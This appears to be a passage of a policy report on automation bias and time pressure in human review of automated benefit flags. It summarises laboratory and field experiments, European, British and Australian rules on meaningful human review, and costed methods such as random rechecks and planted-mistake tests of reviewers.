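Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments also suggest that it matters whether people see the automated advice before or after inspecting the image. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. The shorter limit lowered their accuracy when the advice came first, but not when they had already inspected the image. Salatino and colleagues report that participants in their study agreed with many incorrect recommendations.

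In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people had to reach their own answer from the time they then had to consider the software's suggestion. In tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating numbers, people followed the software more often when they had longer to consider its suggestion, the opposite of what most researchers expected. The effect of the time allowed for a first answer depended on the task.

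These findings are consistent with each other if people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they already have. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, participants started with their own answer. A benefits reviewer usually opens a case because the software has flagged it, and so starts with the software's answer. The experiments that gave the advice first therefore match flag review more closely, and they include the largest increases in acceptance of wrong advice.

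### Experiments from 2024 to 2026

People can rely more on software without accepting more of its mistakes. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether each pair showed the same person, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could then change their own answer. They changed 17.7 percent of their answers at 2 seconds and 14.8 percent at 10 seconds.

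When the system was wrong, seeing its answer cut people's accuracy by 44 percent at 2 seconds, 45 percent at 5 seconds and 31 percent at 10. This pattern is consistent with time pressure making people accept more mistakes, but the differences were not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. People switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 percent of cases where their first answer was a guess, but in only 7 percent of cases where they had felt certain.

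Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning questions and an optional chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. The three experiments had 1,372 participants. In the first, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The second added time pressure, and the chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy whether or not people had to hurry.

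In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. The share of faulty advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Processing targets, by contrast, reward reviewers for finishing a case rather than getting it right, and a reviewer may never find out that a flag she approved was wrong.

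Financial stakes do not always improve how people use automated advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first decision than people under ordinary conditions, and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but were worse overall at telling when to follow it. A separate group with a time limit relied more on the advice and was slightly less accurate. A reviewer who fears a poor rating might take longer over a flag without judging it any better.

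Two smaller results concern overall reliance on automated advice rather than mistakes. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathology, average reliance on the software was 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. People's confidence in their estimates hardly changed. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. They reported that the time limit had no effect on the decisions, but participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had only 4 seconds. The published results do not show how often the participants followed wrong advice.

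Most of these tasks are much shorter than reading a benefit file. The task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) is closer in length. In that study, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents of varying reliability and write an essay justifying a decision. Some could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of their time, and some not at all.

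People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but made little difference for those who started with the chatbot. The groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, which is another reason to be cautious about surveys that ask reviewers how well they check.

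The experiment by Zhi and colleagues suggests that an agency could gain little from tripling the time for each flag if its reviewers still began with the software's conclusion. It cannot show how many mistakes people would have caught, because the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice.

### Public officials and suggested deadlines

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran experiments comparing how participants, including Dutch civil servants, responded to advice from an algorithm and to the same advice from a human expert. They did not find that people simply deferred to the algorithm, which counts against the idea that officials trust a computer just because it is one. But officials could still accept too much wrong advice from both sources. The experiments did not vary the time available, so they do not show how time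 pressure affects officials' responses.

A field experiment in Peru varied deadlines for public employees doing real work. The country's environmental enforcement agency had a large backlog in 2023 and hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear it. The analysts examined reports of suspected violations by companies, brought charges and recommended fines. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 95 of the analysts and 1,405 cases from August to the end of December.

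The agency gave analysts lists of cases and randomly chose which ones would show non-binding suggested completion dates. Analysts finished about 40 percent of manager-assigned cases on time, and a suggested date raised the chance of finishing a case on time by about 4 percentage points. The evidence for this effect is fairly weak because the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, and only after the researchers adjusted for differences between analysts and cases.

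The effect appeared mainly in cases that managers had assigned. When the same analyst had cases with and without dates, a date raised timely completion by 5.3 points if a manager had chosen the cases, but by only 0.5 points if an algorithm had. Analysts may also have worked on the dated cases first. If so, the dates would have changed the order of the work more than the amount.

Ferreira and Cermeño León only partly measured the quality of the work. They compared the size of the fines, how often companies appealed, and whether the appeals succeeded, and found no clear change in any. They had also planned to count the corrections made to each analysis, a more direct measure, but could not.

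Only cases that got far enough have fines or appeals, and the suggested dates may have affected which cases did. Companies appealed in 31 percent of cases, and the results are too imprecise to rule out that a suggested date raised or lowered that rate by 6 or 7 percentage points. Appeals also would not reveal violations that an analyst had overlooked, because a company has no reason to challenge a decision in its favour.

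The Peruvian analysts were not reviewing automated flags, and a suggested date puts much less pressure on people than a weekly quota with names on a whiteboard. The experiment is good evidence that even a mild deadline may change what officials work on, but weak evidence that deadlines do not harm quality.

The same experiment also tested having an algorithm assign cases to analysts. Analysts with algorithm-assigned lists finished a smaller share of their cases on time, by about 5 percentage points, probably because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced people. An agency that distributes flags evenly could also slow its reviews, even if each reviewer's caseload stays the same.

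### From minutes in a laboratory to months under a target

The experiments with limits of a few seconds are most informative about jobs in which all the evidence fits on one screen. Hua and colleagues mention passport control, where officers reportedly have a target of 40 to 70 seconds per traveller. The experiments are less informative about the Dutch reviewers, who had hours per case on average.

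The alien puzzles also differed from benefits work because everything a person needed was on the screen, so another 30 seconds gave them more time to think. In the invented claim, another 30 seconds with the same wage record would not have helped the warehouse worker, because her reviewer needed time to contact the employer and read the payroll. Small increases in time may therefore help less in an agency than in a laboratory, but an increase large enough to get new evidence could help much more.

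Another difference is that participants in all the laboratory experiments could reject the software's advice as easily as accept it. The reviewer with forty flags a day needed much longer to reject a flag than to accept one, which was a reason to approve even flags that were plainly wrong. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a target can distort decisions where rejection takes more work.

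The added effect of months of pressure is harder to judge. Swaroop and colleagues found in their first experiment that people who had worked against a timer kept roughly the same pace after it was removed. If that happens within 20 minutes, a reviewer might keep taking shortcuts after a backlog has cleared. But caseworkers gain experience that online volunteers lack, and some may learn to spot a typical wrong flag quickly.

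An experiment inside an agency could settle more of this, but it would need a lot of flags. Suppose reviewers with light caseloads accept 40 percent of wrong flags and reviewers with heavy caseloads accept 50 percent. Researchers would need about 385 wrong flags in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If 5 percent of flags are wrong, they would have to re-examine about 15,400 flags to find that many. At 30 minutes each, that would take 7,700 hours, or more than five years' work for one person, and longer if reviewers differed greatly from one another. Planting invented claims with known mistakes, much as Rastogi and colleagues reversed predictions, would take far less work.

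## Rules and working methods meant to keep review real

Laws on human review mostly require that the reviewer have the authority, skill and information to change a decision, but not that she have enough time. The Dutch data protection authority has warned that time pressure can make a reviewed decision count as an automated one. Agencies can also protect review by limiting the number of flags, changing caseload targets or testing reviewers with planted mistakes, but there is little evidence of how well these methods work in benefits offices.

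### Time and workload in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine for Uber to this article. European guidelines on Article 22 require the reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the decision, and to consider all relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time per case or maximum caseload.

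The Dutch data protection authority addressed workload in a March 2025 consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It says that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the review will be. It gives no ideal time, because that depends on the decision, but it treats a daily quota of decisions as a risk. It advises organisations to ask how long reviewers usually have, how many cases they assess each day, and whether there is a daily minimum. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the authority had issued its guidelines by the end of July.

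Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), a letter to the Dutch tax office, says that the law may treat a decision as solely automated, even though a person took part, if time pressure or an unclear system hinders the reviewer. This is a regulator's interpretation, not a court ruling, and it does not specify how much pressure is too much.

The tax office told the authority that people were involved in using more than three-quarters of its 100-plus selection tools. Almost 15 percent had no human involvement, and the tax office did not know whether a few others did. The authority did not accept the three-quarters figure as proof of meaningful review. It told the tax office to find out what the reviewers did and to send a plan by 1 December 2025.

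The authority had already advised the government on such tools in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It held that, without a specific law, a risk flag may have significant consequences only after meaningful human review. An ordinary check does not normally count as one. The risk model at the Dutch benefits office might still have broken this rule, because new applicants received nothing until a reviewer had finished.

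The EU's AI Act adds separate oversight duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias and reject its output. Agencies must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Enough time could count as "support", but this requirement does not mention time or workload. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, so a simple wage match could fall outside it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

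### Britain's choice between review and safeguards

On 5 February 2026, Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with more permissive rules, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The old law generally prohibited significant automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, while the new one, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, generally allows them with safeguards. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

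The British regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), contains five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system and its limits;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

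Reviewers should apply these criteria to every decision, not only in occasional spot checks. Organisations should also record how the person was involved. HMRC's 2025 Child Benefit suspensions came before these criteria, but the agency would probably have had trouble meeting them because staff stopped payments before looking at employment records.

The criteria include no test of time or workload, though the ICO has seen how large volumes can affect review. *Meaningful human involvement*, its report on recruitment software, found that most employers believed their managers were making the decisions. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score looks closely at "green" candidates but only glances at "red" ones before rejecting them. Although a person clicked the button, the ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

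An employer in that position can either provide proper review or openly automate the decision and apply the safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or ask for human intervention. A benefits agency would have a similar choice, with tighter limits if it used health data. Having the choice reduces the incentive to pretend that a person decided, but claimants may have to discover mistakes themselves.

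Another gap in the draft guidance is that a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person may not be making a "decision". A risk score clearly evaluates the claimant, but an agency might argue that a fixed wage-matching rule does not, even though fixed rules can do great harm, as Robodebt showed.

The regulator's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft when the consultation opened in March, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described it as forthcoming in mid-November. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which could in principle include a workload test.

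### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people should have a clear way to seek review, and departments should explain in plain language how the process works and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that Australia consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

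These measures could have exposed the flaw in income averaging much earlier, because an expert would have seen it just by reading the rule. They would be less likely to reveal that a reviewer has too many files, because the proposed audits cover the technology, fairness, bias and ease of use, but not staffing.

Australia has since adopted a narrower disclosure rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if software makes, or substantially contributes to, decisions that could significantly affect people. Having a person sign off will not necessarily exempt an agency, but the rule does not specify what that person must do.

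### Green's proposal to prove oversight first

Green argues that rules like these wrongly let an agency use an algorithm because a person will oversee it, without evidence that the person can catch its mistakes. The promise of oversight can also shift blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and later the police chief blamed the investigators.

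He would instead put the burden of proof on the agency before it adopts the software:

1. The agency shows that the use is acceptable, that the software is accurate enough, and that the decision does not need too much individual judgement.
2. It tests whether people can oversee the software, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it.
3. It plans how to monitor their work after launch.
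4. It publishes its case and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Green's approach would not always lead to more human review. If a decision needs little discretion and the software is trustworthy, the software would do most of the work. A well-tested match against weekly payroll might qualify, but Robodebt's averaging would not.

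The strongest version of Green's argument is open to doubt. He acknowledges that Allegheny's call screeners caught many wrong scores. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens is also more hopeful about software that follows fixed rules, and thinks meaningful review of it can generally be arranged well. Green calls it an open question how far better training and design could improve oversight.

A test before launch may also be a poor guide to review a year later. HMRC piloted its Child Benefit checks with experienced staff, then used temporary staff and moved the most important check to the end. Evidence from the pilot would not have covered the process HMRC ended up using. Green's monitoring plan could help, but an agency would need to repeat the test whenever it changed caseloads, staff or the order of the checks.

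Approval also takes time, and payment errors would continue in the meantime. That delay seems acceptable for a scheme like Robodebt, which could have raised hundreds of thousands of false debts. It is harder to justify for a small change to software that already works well, so Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses.

### Limiting flags and timing reviews

An agency can limit the flags it sends to reviewers to the number they can review properly. The invented agency with ten reviewers and 140,000 flags a year would send them only 28,000. HMRC set a similar weekly limit on new Child Benefit enquiries, but it improved its data and checks at the same time, so its results cannot show what the limit achieved.

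A limit works best if the software ranks flags well and nothing happens to claimants whose flags nobody reviews. But leaving flags unreviewed can also cause harm, as it did when DWP left alerts unread and carers' debts kept growing. A limit also does not remove pressure from targets. The Dutch office selected flags according to capacity, but its managers still narrowed the reviews when teams fell behind.

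Logging handling time helps an agency set a realistic limit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests going through the process with reviewers several times, using invented cases if necessary, to see how long a decision takes. Comparing that time with the logs could show whether reviewers are deciding real cases too fast, provided the logs also cover phone calls and other work away from the screen.

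A minimum time per case is much less useful. If an agency required ten minutes for each flag, the warehouse worker's reviewer could spend all ten on the quarterly wage record and learn nothing new, while another could open the weekly payroll and clear her in two. Reviewers would also waste time on obvious mistakes, such as a misplaced comma that turns an ordinary amount into a suspiciously large one. Agencies can use a log to find reviews that were too short to be substantive, but a long review may still be nominal.

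A ten-minute minimum would also be expensive. Reviewing 140,000 flags for ten minutes each takes about 23,300 hours, so the agency would need 17 reviewers instead of ten. The minimum wouldn't ensure that they looked at better evidence.

### Changing what reviewers gain or lose

Ending individual targets would remove one reason to close a case before the evidence arrives. The Dutch evaluation and the Robodebt officers' accounts both link pressure for output to weaker review, but neither shows how many more mistakes reviewers would catch without a target. Work would probably slow down, since even the non-binding dates in Peru seemed to help analysts finish on time, and a firm quota might have a larger effect.

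Managers would still need to know whether the backlog was growing. They could track output for the whole team and use individual figures only to find out why someone was struggling. But a team target can pressure everyone if managers set it without asking how long a proper review takes.

Rejecting a flag should also take no more effort than accepting one. Polish counsellors faced extra work only if they changed a profile. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites research in which a trainer had told them not to make changes "because the Ministry will check it". Requiring a short reason for every decision and checking acceptances as often as rejections would remove that difference. If an agency only shortened the form, staff who feared being checked might still leave wrong profiles unchanged.

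Even with equal paperwork, rejecting a flag takes more work than accepting it if only a rejection requires a call to the employer. To make the effort equal, the agency would have to require that call before either decision, as American unemployment rules generally do. Accepting a flag would then take longer, and claimants might wait days for an answer even if the call took only five minutes. Continuing their payments during the wait would limit the harm.

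### Rechecking a random sample

A second reviewer can estimate how many wrong flags her colleagues accepted by rechecking a random sample of them. If 10 of 200 accepted flags turn out to be wrong, the estimated error rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percent. In an agency that accepts 14,000 flags a year, around 700 people a year may be receiving wrong decisions, with a range of about 380 to 1,250.

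A quality checker should make her own decision before she sees the first one, and she needs better evidence than the original screen showed. Otherwise she may repeat the mistake. The standard she applies also matters, since the Dutch office's quality checkers approved cuts that rested only on missing documents. Because she rechecks only a sample, her work measures the quality of review but does not make the other decisions more meaningful.

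### A test with planted mistakes

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends starting with the simplest measure of review, which is how often staff override the software. Green objects to treating frequent overrides as proof of good oversight. He argues that an agency that expects its software to need constant correction should improve the software or stop using it.

The authority also suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately inserts wrong outputs to see whether reviewers notice. For one reviewer, the test could work like this:

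1. Staff outside the review team invent 50 claims with wrong flags. Each has evidence that would clear the claimant, such as a weekly payroll and an employer's telephone number that a tester answers.
2. They mix these with 950 ordinary flags. The reviewer knows that the agency runs such tests, but not which claims are invented, and works at her usual pace.
3. The agency removes her decisions on the invented claims before they can trigger letters, affect performance figures or feed back into the software.
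4. She rejects 10 of the 50 wrong flags, so her catch rate is 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

Chance could have made her result a little better or worse. A standard formula for the 95 percent range, called the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the catch rate, 0.2, n is the number of planted flags, 50, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent range. The result is 0.22 ± 0.11, or about 11 to 33 percent. With only 10 planted flags and two caught, the range would be about 6 to 51 percent, too wide to be very useful.

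Even at the top of the range, she misses two-thirds of the wrong flags. If 5 percent of the 950 ordinary flags are also wrong, and she catches those at the same rate as she caught the planted mistakes, she will fail to clear about 38 people who should have been cleared. This estimate assumes the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as real ones.

A catch rate of 20 percent may also overstate her accuracy. A reviewer who rejected every fifth flag without reading any of them would also be expected to catch 10 of the 50 wrong flags. The agency should therefore also plant 50 flags that it knows to be correct. If she rejects 10 of those too, the test provides no evidence that she can tell correct flags from wrong ones.

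The test does not show why she missed the other 40. To find out whether time was the cause, the agency could halve her caseload and plant 50 new mistakes of similar difficulty. If she then caught 25, the range would be about 37 to 63 percent, clearly better than before. But she might have improved with practice, so a safer test would use a group of reviewers and assign the lighter load at random.

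The authority gives no results from organisations that have tried this. It warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to challenge an algorithm. An agency could reduce that risk by using the monitoring data to correct caseloads and procedures instead of punishing individuals.

### Staff time and delay

The figures below are for the invented agency with ten reviewers and, except in the first row, assume that it limits itself to 28,000 flags a year. The extra minutes, the fall in output and the time needed to invent a claim are also assumptions.

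| Method | Cost in staff time | Other cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Review every flag for 30 minutes | 40 more reviewers | Time to recruit and train them |
| Limit flags to capacity | None | 112,000 potential errors go unreviewed each year |
| Log handling time | Little, if the software already records it | Staff may feel watched |
| End individual targets | None directly | 1,400 fewer reviews a year if output falls by 5% |
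| Write a reason for each acceptance, at 3 minutes each | About 1,330 hours a year if staff accept 95% of flags | About 2,660 fewer reviews |
| Recheck 200 accepted flags | 100 hours | 200 fewer reviews |
| Plant 50 wrong and 50 correct flags, at 2 hours to invent and 30 minutes to review each | 250 hours | 500 fewer reviews |

The recheck and the planted test together would take 350 hours, or 2.5 percent of the reviewers' time. Neither would delay most claimants much, and the agency could do both before deciding whether it needed 40 more people.
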